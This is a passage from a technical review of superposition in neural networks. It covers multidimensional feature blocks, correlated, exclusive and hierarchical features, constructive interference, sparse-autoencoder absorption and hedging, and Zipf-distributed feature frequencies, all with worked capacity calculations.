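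Engels and colleagues give a lower estimate of how many subspaces fit. They build blocks from nearly orthogonal vectors and bound the overlap between blocks by its worst case. This guarantees about exp(C·dμ²/r²)/r blocks of dimension r for some constant C, so making features six-dimensional divides the exponent by 36. They suggest that, if this bound is tight, there is a strong incentive for networks to represent features in as few dimensions as possible. The bound isn't tight, because more blocks fit when the subspaces are chosen at random. The chance that two random subspaces overlap by more than μ is roughly proportional to s^(2r−3) · exp(−s²/2), where s = μ√d, so for small r the block dimension changes the power of s but not the exponential factor.

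A guarantee that covers every value is harder to meet for blocks than for boolean features. An active boolean feature has only one value, so its interference with a given readout has a fixed sign. An active block can point anywhere in its subspace, so for almost any set of k active blocks, some choice of values makes all the interference add up in the same direction, to a total of about k√(r/d). With r = 6 and k = 10, keeping this total below 1/2 takes about 2,400 dimensions for a single typical support. Covering every support and every value with random subspaces takes at most about 66,000 dimensions, compared with 25,789 for one-dimensional features under the same kind of argument.

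Blocks that are often active are better off with their own dimensions, like the dense features in the previous section. We estimated earlier that each unit of squared length uses the capacity of about 66 dimensions, so a six-dimensional feature of length 1 should have its own subspace if it is active more than about 9 percent of the time. Claude's character count is probably active more often than that in wrapped text, though perhaps not in text as a whole. Gurnee and colleagues note that its subspace is densely active in their data and so less suited to superposition.

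### Which capacity results have a block version

The storage results carry over most easily. Iverson and O show that any ⌈1/μ⌉ of the subspaces (1/μ rounded up) are linearly independent. Two different sets of k active blocks involve at most 2k subspaces, so if 2k is at most ⌈1/μ⌉, they can't produce the same activations. At d = 4,096 and the smallest μ that the Welch bound allows, this allows up to 13 active features for r = 6 and 32 for r = 1. Researchers in compressed sensing have long used block coherence in this way to recover signals whose nonzero entries come in blocks.

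Adler and Shavit's counting bound also still holds, because it assumes nothing about how the network stores its inputs. Among constructions, Linsefors and Bushnaq's packing of small networks that carry continuous values is the closest to a block version. If each small network handles one six-dimensional feature instead of a single number, only 1/36 as many fit. But their proof keeps each small network's values separate, so it does not cover functions that combine any two of a million blocks.

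No work cited here proves block versions of the universal AND, the d^(3/2) bound for deep circuits, Adler and Shavit's near-quadratic construction, or the sharp thresholds of Li and colleagues. It isn't obvious what should replace the AND. Comparing a character count with a line width requires a function of two curves, and adding an offset to a number requires rotations on several circles. Stating a theorem would require choosing a family of such functions and specifying how accurately a later layer must read the results. Modell notes that even the storage of multidimensional features in superposition has received little attention.

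## Independent features and features that occur together, exclude or imply each other

Features in text are rarely independent. A passage that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas, and every passage about owls is also about birds. Worst-case guarantees cover such combinations, but the typical-input theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues and the basic toy model of Elhage and colleagues both assume independent features.

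### Four relations

Write p_i for the frequency of feature i and P(i, j) for the share of inputs on which i and j are both active. The covariance

Cov(b_i, b_j) = P(i, j) − p_i p_j

compares this share with what chance alone would give. The table defines four relations and gives numbers for a feature i that is active on 1 percent of inputs and a feature j that is active on 0.1 percent.

| Relation | Condition | Example | Both active | Covariance |
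|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | P(i, j) = p_i p_j | a passage mentions a Tuesday; it mentions a violin | 0.001% | 0 |
| Positive correlation | P(i, j) > p_i p_j | it mentions December; it mentions Christmas | 0.01%, if ten times chance | 0.00009 |
| Mutual exclusion | P(i, j) = 0 | a word starts with S; it starts with T | 0% | −0.00001 |
| Hierarchy (j implies i) | P(i, j) = p_j | a word starts with S; it is the word "short" | 0.1% | 0.00099 |

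Hierarchy is an extreme form of positive correlation between a more general feature, the parent, and a more specific one, the child. Exclusion has little effect on the covariance, because two rare features would almost never be active together even if they were independent.

### Where the proof uses independence

In the theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, the interference that remains on the reading of feature i after subtracting the bias is

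N_i = Σ (φ_i · φ_j)(b_j − p), summed over all j other than i,

where p = k/m is the frequency of every feature. Independence enters the proof twice. It lets the variances of the separate terms add up to the total variance V, which is at most k/d for a tight dictionary. It is also a condition of Bernstein's inequality, which limits the probability that N_i exceeds t in size to

2exp(−(t²/2)/(V + μt/3)),

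where μ is again the largest overlap. The last step, adding up the failure probabilities of all m readouts, works for dependent features too.

For dependent features, the variance is

V = φ_iᵀ Φ Cov(b) Φᵀ φ_i,

where Cov(b) is the matrix of all covariances, with the row and column of feature i set to zero. This contains a new term for every pair of other features j and l, equal to Cov(b_j, b_l)(φ_i · φ_j)(φ_i · φ_l). Two positively correlated features therefore add to the variance if they push the reading in the same direction and reduce it if they push in opposite directions.

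Suppose that features come in bundles of g that always switch on together, and that different bundles are independent. Bernstein's inequality still works if each bundle counts as one term. A bundle can contribute up to gμ, and V can reach gk/d, so the guarantee becomes

k ≤ (d/g)(1/(8 ln(2m/δ)) − gμ/6).

With a million features, 4,096 dimensions, δ = 0.01 and the smallest possible overlaps, the original theorem covered 16 active features on average. The new formula covers 2 for features that always occur in pairs and none for triples. These figures are pessimistic because they allow for every bundle pushing in a single direction.

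### Correlations and a random dictionary

A dictionary drawn at random, without regard to the data, gives every set of k active features the same chance of failure, whether or not they usually occur together. The members of a bundle point in unrelated directions, so the new terms in the variance formula are positive as often as negative and average to zero.

Correlations can still matter in three ways. The first is that they make the number of active features swing more widely from one input to the next. Suppose that 20 features are active on average and that the layer can recover up to 62, the typical-input limit for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. If features come in bundles of g, the standard deviation of the number of active features is about √(20g):

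| Bundle size g | Standard deviation | Inputs with more than 62 active features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 4.5 | about 1 in 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 10 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 14 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 20 | 1.9% |

An average of 20 active features is therefore safe if the features are independent, but not if a topic activates many of them together. Mutual exclusion makes the count vary less. A group in which exactly one feature is always active, such as the features for a word's first letter, adds the same amount to the count every time.

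The second way is through repetition. A fixed dictionary produces the same interference each time the same combination occurs, so failures concentrate on particular combinations. There are also fewer combinations to get right, so the union bound over supports requires less width. Hierarchy can reduce this width substantially. Suppose 12 features are active because a passage mentions three things, each of which implies three more general features. A million features then allow at most 1.7 × 10¹⁷ such supports, and about 5,600 dimensions are enough for all of them, compared with 15,800 for arbitrary sets of 12.

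Third, a trained dictionary can fit the correlations, unlike a random one. This probably matters most, and the evidence below is mostly about it.

### What exclusive features save

It might seem that exclusion should help as much as hierarchy, since it also rules out combinations. But it rules out very few. If m features form groups of c, with at most one active per group, the share of supports that remains is about

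exp(−(c − 1)k(k − 1)/(2m)).

Suppose a million features are split into groups of 100, with at most one feature active per group. If ten features are active in total, 99.6 percent of supports remain, because ten features picked at random rarely include two from the same group. The width sufficient for all remaining supports falls by less than one dimension out of 11,374. Even with ten groups of 100,000 features and one feature active in every group, it falls by only 6 percent.

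A network gains much more if it arranges the feature vectors to take advantage of which features exclude each other. Two mutually exclusive features can share one axis as +1 and −1, because this code fails only when both are present. A layer with 4,096 orthogonal axes could therefore store 8,192 features in exclusive pairs. Even with one feature from every pair active at once, there would be no interference.

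Larger groups allow a more compact code. A cube in ten dimensions has 1,024 corners, so a group of 1,024 exclusive features can have one corner each. Neighbouring corners overlap by 0.8, so a threshold at 0.9 leaves a margin of 0.1. If every group has its own ten dimensions, 4,096 dimensions hold 409 groups, or about 419,000 features, and all 409 groups can be active together. A random dictionary of the same size supports about 64 active features. However, the cube code's smaller margin leaves little room for noise from other sources. One could also describe this code as ten signed features per group instead of 1,024 boolean ones. Which description fits better depends on what later layers read.

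The gain comes from keeping the groups apart. If exclusive features form opposite pairs along axes that overlap at random, interference of +1/2 wrongly switches on one member of a pair and interference of −1/2 wrongly switches on the other. Errors can then arise in as many ways as if each feature had its own direction, so pairing saves almost nothing.

Exclusion also makes some computations unnecessary, since the AND of two exclusive features is always 0. For a million features in groups of 100, this removes only 0.01 percent of the pairwise ANDs. Li and colleagues show that when very few features are active relative to the width, reading the ANDs reliably takes no more width, to first order, than recovering the features, so dropping ANDs would save no width to that order. At d = 4,096, the limit is 25 active features with all ANDs and 62 with none. Dropping ANDs could therefore raise the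 limit, but only if the network can drop a large share of them, because the errors that set the limit could fall on any pair.

Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on sets of features in which only one could be active at a time. With two dimensions, the models tended to let these features interfere and favored negative overlaps, as the calculation above predicts.

Ivanov and colleagues call this kind of sharing incidental interference. For example, marine biology and abstract algebra can share dimensions because they rarely appear in the same text. They contrast this with structural interference, which occurs between related features. In their example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle, while "heads" and "tails" lie on a separate axis.

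To measure sharing they use the fractional dimensionality that Elhage and colleagues introduced,

D_i = ‖φ_i‖⁴ / Σ (φ_i · φ_j)², summed over all j including i,

which is the share of a dimension that feature i has to itself. It is 2/3 for "rock" and 1/2 for "heads", and the five features add up to the three dimensions they occupy. Ivanov and colleagues prove that whenever the total equals the number of dimensions, the features divide into clusters that lie in mutually orthogonal subspaces. In 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features and 16 to 512 dimensions, the total came close to this limit, though a few features in the sparsest runs spread across several subspaces.

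Those toy models used equally important and equally sparse features that switched on independently, so their clusters did not come from the features' meanings or from features excluding each other. If a triangle or an opposite pair appears in a trained model, we cannot tell which kind of interference produced it without checking how often the features in it occur together.

### Interference that helps

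Positively correlated features need a different arrangement. Suppose two features always occur together and their vectors overlap by 0.3. When they are on, the readout for each is 1.3, and neither can cause a false alarm for the other because neither is ever on alone. With an overlap of −0.3, each readout would be 0.7, which is closer to the threshold.

Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models represented correlated features in orthogonal directions where possible. When there wasn't enough room, the models placed correlated features close together, and with even less room, they merged them into their principal component, the one direction along which the pair varied most. In an experiment with three correlated pairs, very sparse features formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became less sparse, each pair collapsed into one direction. A larger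 model with two sets of correlated features kept the features within each set nearly orthogonal and let the two sets overlap, so interference mostly affected features that seldom occurred together.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, arguing that interference can help represent a feature. They call this constructive interference. The simplest case is ten features that always occur together. If all ten have the same direction and a length of 1/√10, each contributes 1/10 to every reading, and the contributions add up to 1. Nine tenths of each reading is interference from the other nine features, yet all ten readings are correct, and the features use one dimension instead of ten.

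The variance formula above would count all of that interference as noise, but it is harmless because it appears exactly when the feature itself does. Only interference that the feature's own presence does not predict makes a readout less accurate. The code is fragile because it relies on the ten features occurring together. If a feature occurs without the other nine, its readout is 0.1, and if it is missing while the other nine are present, its readout is 0.9.

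Prieto and colleagues derive a general condition from linear autoencoders. The best linear autoencoder with d dimensions projects its input onto the d principal components. If the covariance matrix of the features has rank at most d, this loses nothing, and for features measured from their averages the interference is

(1 − ‖φ_i‖²) × the value of feature i.

This condition is strict because rank d means that the m features obey at least m − d exact linear relations, leaving only d quantities to store. Independent features can never meet it, because their covariance matrix has rank m. Features in real text meet it approximately, and the remaining error is the variance outside the first d components. In a non-linear model, correlations can supply much of the signal while a ReLU with a negative bias removes interference.

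Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, favours constructive interference. If a network filters out interference as noise, each of the m feature vectors needs a length of about 1, so their squared lengths add up to about m. For the projection, which uses constructive interference, they add up to only d, the number of dimensions. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the projection has about a tenth of the total squared weight.

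### Words from Wikipedia in a small autoencoder

Prieto and colleagues tested the idea on text where they knew the features. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words, other than common function words, in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained an autoencoder on about 1.6 million such inputs, using the same design as the toy model of Elhage and colleagues.

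With 200 dimensions, the word vectors formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, as expected from the argument about weights.

The word "Beatles" shows both mechanisms. When it was the only word in the input, the autoencoder hardly reconstructed it. In real passages, its reconstruction reached an R² above 0.5 on held-out data, and the other words improved it in 81 percent of the passages containing "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and bias suppressed the false positive. A theorem that only considers whether a readout works for one active feature would classify this word as lost.

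About eight in nine of the words the model represented still depended on non-linear filtering. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5, and a further 4,073 words needed the ReLU. Presumably neither decoder recovered the remaining 5,400 well enough. Rare words, which make up most of a large dictionary, were mainly among those that needed the ReLU or were not recovered. The inputs also covered long stretches of text, so many more words were active at once than in a single sentence. That makes the setting less sparse than the boolean model assumes and probably more favourable to principal components.

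Correlations between words can also explain why language models arrange features such as weekdays and months in circles. In WikiText, "January" occurs more often with "December" and "February" than with "August". The principal components of the month words alone form a circle, and so did the twelve month vectors in an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. The vector for "Christmas" pointed towards the winter months, so "December" helped to reconstruct it. In a passage that listed all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancelled out.

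How an autoencoder arranges correlated features depends on how many dimensions it has. In a synthetic test with 12 features correlated in a ring, the autoencoder arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, put them in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and gave each feature its own direction when it had twelve.

But circles and maps can also appear without any correlation in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the compass direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once. A linear probe could read the coordinates of cities it had not seen, with an R² of 0.98. The full network was 98 percent accurate. Its accuracy was 93 percent when only the coordinate directions were kept and 22 percent when they were removed. The network arranged the cities on a map because the task required their coordinates. A weekday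 circle in a language model could likewise come from what the task requires, or it could come from correlations in the data. The seven separate spokes that Gupta and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B fit co-occurrence somewhat better, since seven correlated words produce seven points with nothing between them.

### The geometry of parents and children

For hierarchies, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, propose a specific arrangement. A child's vector equals its parent's vector plus a refinement orthogonal to it. The vector for "bird" would be the vector for "animal" plus a direction that separates birds from other animals. Steering from "bird" to "fish" would then change the kind of animal without making the text any less about animals. The test is whether

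cos(φ_child − φ_parent, φ_parent)

is close to zero. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 concepts in Google's Gemma from WordNet, a database that links nouns to more general nouns, and reported that the results supported the theory. The conference version adds LLaMA-3.

They also prove that the members of a category form a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle or tetrahedron, if the model can express every probability distribution over those members. A simplex with 1,024 corners needs 1,023 dimensions, compared with ten for the cube. The cube is too small because a model that can give "owl" a 60 percent probability and "robin" 40 percent has to represent mixtures, and different mixtures can land on the same point in the cube. Features that exclude each other in the world may therefore save a network very few dimensions if it has to represent how likely each one is.

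Two later posts dispute the evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* and the earlier *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* report that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where no hierarchy exists. A short calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that the vectors of individual words are orthogonal and have length 1, and take the average over a set of words as the vector for a concept. If the parent covers n words and the child covers some of those same words, then

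φ_child · φ_parent = 1/n = φ_parent · φ_parent,

so the refinement is exactly orthogonal to the parent. This holds for any set of words and any subset of it, whatever the words mean. The estimator that Park and colleagues used is more elaborate than an average, but the calculation suggests that nested word lists alone could produce much of the effect. The objection to the simplices is similar, since any four points that do not lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron.

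Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept the pattern but attribute it to a simpler cause, word co-occurrence. They found that how often two words occur together falls roughly exponentially with their distance in WordNet's tree. From this they derived that the principal components of word vectors should first split broad branches, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. The prediction matched both the vectors from word2vec, an older method that builds them directly from co-occurrence, and the vectors Gemma 2B uses to score output words. Both matches were much better than when the words were shuffled.

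Nava and Wyart also constructed vectors from the decay curve alone, and these approximately passed Park and colleagues' orthogonality test. The result did not hold when concepts were assigned to the wrong parents. That control does not answer the objection about nested lists, because shuffling parents breaks the nesting as well as the meaning. Nested lists of unrelated words would be a better control. Nava and Wyart still give a good reason not to treat the geometry as a special mechanism for hierarchies, and their theory makes a prediction about the order of the splits that does not obviously follow from nesting alone.

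Their decay curve also gives an idea of what hierarchy does to readouts. For a small taxonomy of organisms, the fitted overlap between two concepts at distance s in the tree is exp(−1.235s), if all vectors have the same length. That is 0.29 between parent and child and 0.08 between siblings, compared with about 0.02 between random vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Suppose that a network added such vectors as boolean features. A passage about a robin would activate "robin", "bird", "animal" and "organism", and together they would raise the reading for "owl" to

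0.08 + 0.29 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.48 (before rounding),

which uses up almost the entire margin of 0.5. Interference in the other direction is harmless, because "owl" can raise the reading for "bird" only when "bird" is active anyway. Hierarchy therefore makes parents easier to read and children harder. A readout that points only along the child's refinement avoids the largest part of the problem, because it does not respond to the parent at all.

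### Absorption

Hierarchy also distorts the output of sparse autoencoders, which most measurements of features rely on. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that sparse autoencoders tend to merge a parent feature into the latents for its children, an effect they named "feature absorption".

One toy model has four orthogonal features. One of them, the parent, is active on 25 percent of inputs, and each of the others on 5 percent. When all four were independent, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features, the child, occurred only together with the parent, the parent's latent switched off whenever the child was present, and the child's latent learned the sum of the two features' directions.

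The penalty on active latents explains this. A faithful dictionary uses an average of 0.30 active latents for these two features, because both latents fire when the child is present. After absorption, the parent's latent fires on 20 percent of inputs and the child's on 5 percent, for an average of 0.25. The reconstruction is equally exact, so any pressure towards sparsity favours the unfaithful dictionary.

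The same thing happens in language models. An autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B had a latent that fired on most words starting with S but not on "short". A latent specific to "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe direction. Removing the component along that direction from the latent eliminated its effect on the model's spelling of the word, which is strong evidence that the latent carried the first-letter information.

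Chanin and colleagues counted a case as absorption when the usual latents for a letter did not activate on a word that a probe classified correctly, and a single other latent aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in wider and sparser autoencoders. The count misses cases where several latents absorb the feature together, so it probably underestimates absorption. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to another token. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a later metric by Karvonen and colleagues that measures each latent's contribution to the probe directly and gives more consistent results across layers.

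Absorption makes a parent feature and its child look mutually exclusive when co-activation is estimated from their latents. In the toy model, the child never occurs without the parent, but their latents never fire together. Counting active latents also underestimates the number of active features. "Owl", "bird", "animal" and "organism" count as four active features in the boolean model but could appear as a single latent. The recovery theorem of Peng and colleagues does not rule this out, because it assumes that each of any two features sometimes occurs without the other, and a child never occurs without its parent.

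Absorption may not always be a mistake. If a network stores "bird" as "animal" plus a refinement, as Park and colleagues propose, a latent that combines the two directions matches the network's vector for "bird". The activations are the same whether the network adds one combined vector or two separate ones. The "animal" latent still misleads anyone who uses it to detect animals, because it stays inactive on birds.

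### Hedging

Absorption requires enough latents for both features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied what happens when there are too few. They trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two orthogonal features, the first active on 25 percent of inputs. What the latent learned depended on how the features were related:

- When the features were independent, the latent learned the first one correctly.
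- When the second feature occurred only with the first, on a fifth of those inputs, the latent mixed in the second at about a quarter of the strength of the first.
- Under a weaker positive correlation, it also mixed them, unless the sparsity penalty was high.
- When the second feature was less common in the presence of the first, the latent included a negative amount of it, and a higher penalty did not help.

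One can calculate the mixture in the second case. Ignoring biases, the best single direction for reconstruction is the leading eigenvector of the matrix with 0.25 and 0.05 on the diagonal and 0.05 elsewhere. The ratio of its components is 0.24, consistent with the experiment. Hedging therefore results from the squared error, unlike absorption, which results from the sparsity penalty.

To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continued training. If an existing latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, its direction should shift along the new latent's direction. This happened in autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B at every size from 128 to 65,536 latents, most strongly at 4,096 or fewer. For example, when a new latent learned to represent style sheets in web pages, an existing latent for the HTML attribute that links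 to them lost part of the new latent's direction.

Larger autoencoders show more absorption and less hedging, so no size avoids both. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested groups of latents each to reconstruct the input on its own, reduce absorption but increase hedging, because the inner groups are small. The two errors push a parent feature's latent in opposite directions, and giving the inner groups less weight partly balances them. In Gemma, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step inwards improved several benchmarks, though the best balance differs between features.

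Hedging also makes it harder to tell whether trained networks arrange correlated features close together. It tilts a latent towards the features that occur with it and away from those that do not, even if the network's own vectors are orthogonal. An autoencoder's dictionary can therefore show the pattern that constructive interference predicts even when the network does not use constructive interference. Prieto and colleagues suggest their word data as a benchmark for autoencoders, since it has realistic correlations and the true feature vectors are known.

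## Equal features and features of very unequal frequency and importance

Even independent features can differ in frequency and in importance to the network. The theorem of Hänni and colleagues applies the same tolerance ε to every feature, whether it is on for half of all inputs or for one in a million. The random-support theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues also gives every feature the same frequency, k/m. Training does not require equal accuracy on every feature, because it minimises an average loss, in which errors on a rare or unimportant feature count for little.

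### Frequency and importance

A feature's frequency p_i is separate from its importance I_i, which is how much an error of a given size on that feature matters. Elhage and colleagues chose the importances in their toy model and gave every feature the same frequency in most runs. In a language model, a feature's importance instead depends on how much worse the model's predictions become when the feature's value is wrong.

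Frequency and importance both affect the cost of leaving a feature out. If a boolean feature always reads 0, the reading is off by 1 whenever the feature is on, so the average cost is I_i p_i. Their effects on interference differ. If the vectors of features i and j overlap by c and the readouts are linear, each feature disturbs the other's readout whenever it is on, and the pair costs about

c²(I_i p_j + I_j p_i).

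Suppose that feature A is on for 10 percent of inputs and has importance 1, while feature B is on for 0.01 percent and has importance 1,000. Leaving out either one adds 0.1 to the loss. With an overlap of 0.1, B's interference with A adds only 0.000001, but A's interference with B adds 1, ten times as much as leaving B out. A model therefore has to limit how much common features interfere with a rare but important one, even though the rare feature barely interferes with them.

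Frequency alone is also a poor guide to which latents matter in a sparse autoencoder. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) kept only the top-ranked latents and measured how well they reconstructed the activations of Gemma-2-2b. Ranking latents by their mean squared activation, which combines frequency with size, gave better reconstructions than ranking them by frequency, regardless of how many latents they kept. A latent's importance for reconstruction may still differ from its importance for the model's predictions.

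### A million features under Zipf's law

Word frequencies are heavy-tailed, so the many rare words together make up a large share of any text. According to Zipf's law, the frequency of the i-th most common word is proportional to 1/i^α, with α close to 1. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) traces this observation back more than a century and calls it a stylised fact, since real frequency curves often bend or have two distinct parts.

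Features of text might follow a similar law. Take m = 1,000,000 features with frequencies proportional to 1/i and an average of 50 active at once. The sum of 1/i up to a million is 14.39, so the frequencies are

p_i = (50/14.39)/i = 3.47/i.

This gives the three most common features frequencies of 347, 174 and 116 percent. Capping these at 100 percent lowers the average number of active features to about 47. About 34 features would be on more than 10 percent of the time, which is Sun and colleagues' threshold for calling a latent dense. The rarest would be on about 3.5 times per million inputs.

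| Ranks | Share of all features | Average number active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 34 | 0.003% | 10.9 |
| 35 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 11.7 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.0 |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 9% | 8.0 |
| 100,001 to 1,000,000 | 90% | 8.0 |

If all features were equally frequent, each would be active once in 20,000 inputs. In this example, about 93 percent of features are rarer than that, and the most common are thousands of times more frequent. Uniform sparsity therefore cannot hold if feature frequencies follow anything like Zipf's law, even when the average number of active features is small.

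This inequality makes storage easier. By the earlier estimate for 4,096 dimensions, a feature that is on more than about 1.5 percent of the time uses less capacity if it has its own dimension. About 230 features are on that often, and they account for 17 or 18 of the active ones. The other 3,866 dimensions then have to represent about 29 active sparse features, and on a typical input they can recover at most about 59. With equal frequencies, the layer would have to represent 50 active features and could recover at most 62.

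### Measured frequencies

Most measurements of feature frequencies come from sparse autoencoders, and they are roughly consistent with Zipf's law. Peter and Søgaard trained autoencoders with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents on the second layer of Gemma-2-2b. In the middle of the frequency range, the exponent α was between 1.00 and 1.20, with an R² of about 0.87 to 0.89. The rarest latents fired less often than a power law predicts. This may partly reflect the small sample of 100,000 tokens, in which a latent that fires 3.5 times per million tokens would fire 0.35 times on average.

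Dense retrievers, search models that match queries to documents by the similarity of their vectors, show a similar pattern. *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained autoencoders on several of them, with 32,768 latents and 16 active per token, and treated the latents as a vocabulary. One retriever's latents had approximately Zipfian frequencies over a large collection of web passages. A group of very common latents stood apart, and the frequencies of the rest fell less steeply with rank than those of natural words. The latents also worked as search terms in BM25, a classic scoring formula that gives rare words more weight. The autoencoders were trained without search data, and their training objective did not require Zipfian frequencies.

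Image features can be even more unequal. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) reports α between 1.20 and 2.32 on seven image datasets, where a feature's frequency is the share of images that activate it. Between 0.25 and 1.83 percent of the active latents fired in more than half of the images. Counting by image or document gives higher frequencies than counting by token, because a latent needs to fire only once in the whole image or document. Exponents based on these counts are therefore not directly comparable with exponents based on token counts.

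All these measurements describe the latents an autoencoder found, and autoencoders find common features more easily. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic first published in 2024, looked for latents that represented specific concepts. A dictionary was more than 50 percent likely to include a concept if the concept's frequency in the training data exceeded a threshold slightly below 1/n, where n is the number of latents that ever fire. Finding a dedicated latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore take about a billion such latents. This fits Peng and colleagues' theorem that larger dictionaries recover more features, starting with the most common. The model may still have a concept that lacks a dedicated latent, since several related latents may represent it together.

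*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that autoencoders also reconstruct single tokens less accurately when the tokens are rarer. But the most common tokens are not the most likely to have their own latents. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that 66.5 percent of latents dedicated to a single token belonged to tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, and only 5.7 percent to the thousand most common tokens. The paper attributes this to function words such as "the" depending more on context, which lets a model represent them through other features. A token's frequency therefore does not by itself determine how much space its feature gets.

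### How training divides the dimensions

Elhage and colleagues found that a trained network can ignore a feature, store it in superposition, or give it its own dimension. They trained small models with two features and one dimension, holding the first feature's importance at 1 while varying the second's from 0.1 to 10 and the frequency of both features. The outcome changed abruptly as importance and frequency varied, which they describe as a phase change.

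A calculation with boolean features shows why. Suppose both features are on independently with probability p, and the second has importance I. If the dimension goes to the first feature, the second always reads 0, at an average cost of Ip. Giving the dimension to the second costs p. Storing them as +1 and −1 fails only when both are on, at a cost of (1 + I)p². With p = 0.05, the cheapest choice is:

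- to ignore the second feature if its importance is below 0.053,
- to store both in superposition if its importance is between 0.053 and 19,
- to give the dimension to the second feature and ignore the first if its importance is above 19.

Each arrangement's loss changes smoothly, but the best arrangement switches where two losses cross. If the features are on more than half the time, sharing never has the lowest loss of these options. Training can also end in arrangements this calculation leaves out. Shi and colleagues describe a comment on the original paper in which Tom McGrath adds a fourth outcome for a model without biases. When both features are important and often active, their vectors can point in the same direction, even if the features are uncorrelated.

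Frequency also affects how much space a stored feature gets. In another experiment, five equal features that were each active 5 percent of the time formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions. When Elhage and colleagues made one of them more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they made it less frequent, the others moved closer, and below a certain frequency the network stopped representing it and the other four formed two opposite pairs.

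Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain such outcomes as the division of a limited budget. The budget is the layer's d dimensions, and a feature's capacity C_i is its share, the same quantity as the fractional dimensionality D_i in the previous section. Suppose that extra capacity for a feature never increases the loss L, and that every division of the budget is possible. At the minimum of the loss, there is then a common price λ such that

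- −∂L/∂C_i = λ for every feature that shares dimensions,
- −∂L/∂C_i ≥ λ for a feature with a dimension of its own,
- −∂L/∂C_i ≤ λ for a feature the network ignores.

Each feature that shares a dimension receives capacity until a little more would reduce the loss equally for all such features. Some features are important enough to get a full dimension, and more capacity would still reduce the loss more for them than for the features that share. Others get no capacity because even the first small share would reduce the loss less. If returns increase with capacity instead of diminishing, no features share a dimension.

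Scherlis and colleagues solved this problem exactly for a network that must compute the sum of v_i x_i² with d neurons that square their inputs. The features x_i are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and v_i is the importance of feature i. The answer depends on the kurtosis κ, the average of x_i⁴, which is large for features that are usually 0. A feature that is on with probability p, with values of equal size and either sign, has κ = 1/p. When κ is above 3,

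C_i = ((κ − 1)v_i/λ − 2)/(κ − 3),

with negative results set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. Features share dimensions if their importance is between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ. When κ is 3 or less, as for features that are on at least a third of the time, the d most important features get one dimension each and the network ignores the rest.

With a million features, 4,096 dimensions and importance proportional to 1/i, the formula gives very different allocations depending on how often features are on:

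| Frequency of every feature | Own dimension | Shared dimensions | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 or more | 4,096 | 0 | 995,904 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1,030 | about 49,900 | about 949,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | about 490 | about 999,500 | 0 |

Sparsity allows the network to keep unimportant features, but the features get very unequal shares of its dimensions. In the last row, the least important feature gets about 0.0004 of a dimension. The boolean theorems correspond to the special case where all features are equally important and none may be ignored. The numbers apply only to this quadratic network, but Scherlis and colleagues report that the phase diagram also predicted the behaviour of two-layer networks with other activation functions.

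### How the loss falls with width

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that when superposition is weak, feature frequencies determine how quickly a network's loss falls as the network gets wider, but when superposition is strong, they usually do not.

Liu and colleagues used the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, with features that were equally important but differed in frequency. They tested frequencies that fell with rank i exponentially, linearly, or as the power law 1/i^1.2. An average of one feature was active per input, and active features had values spread uniformly between 0 and 2. The larger models had 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions.

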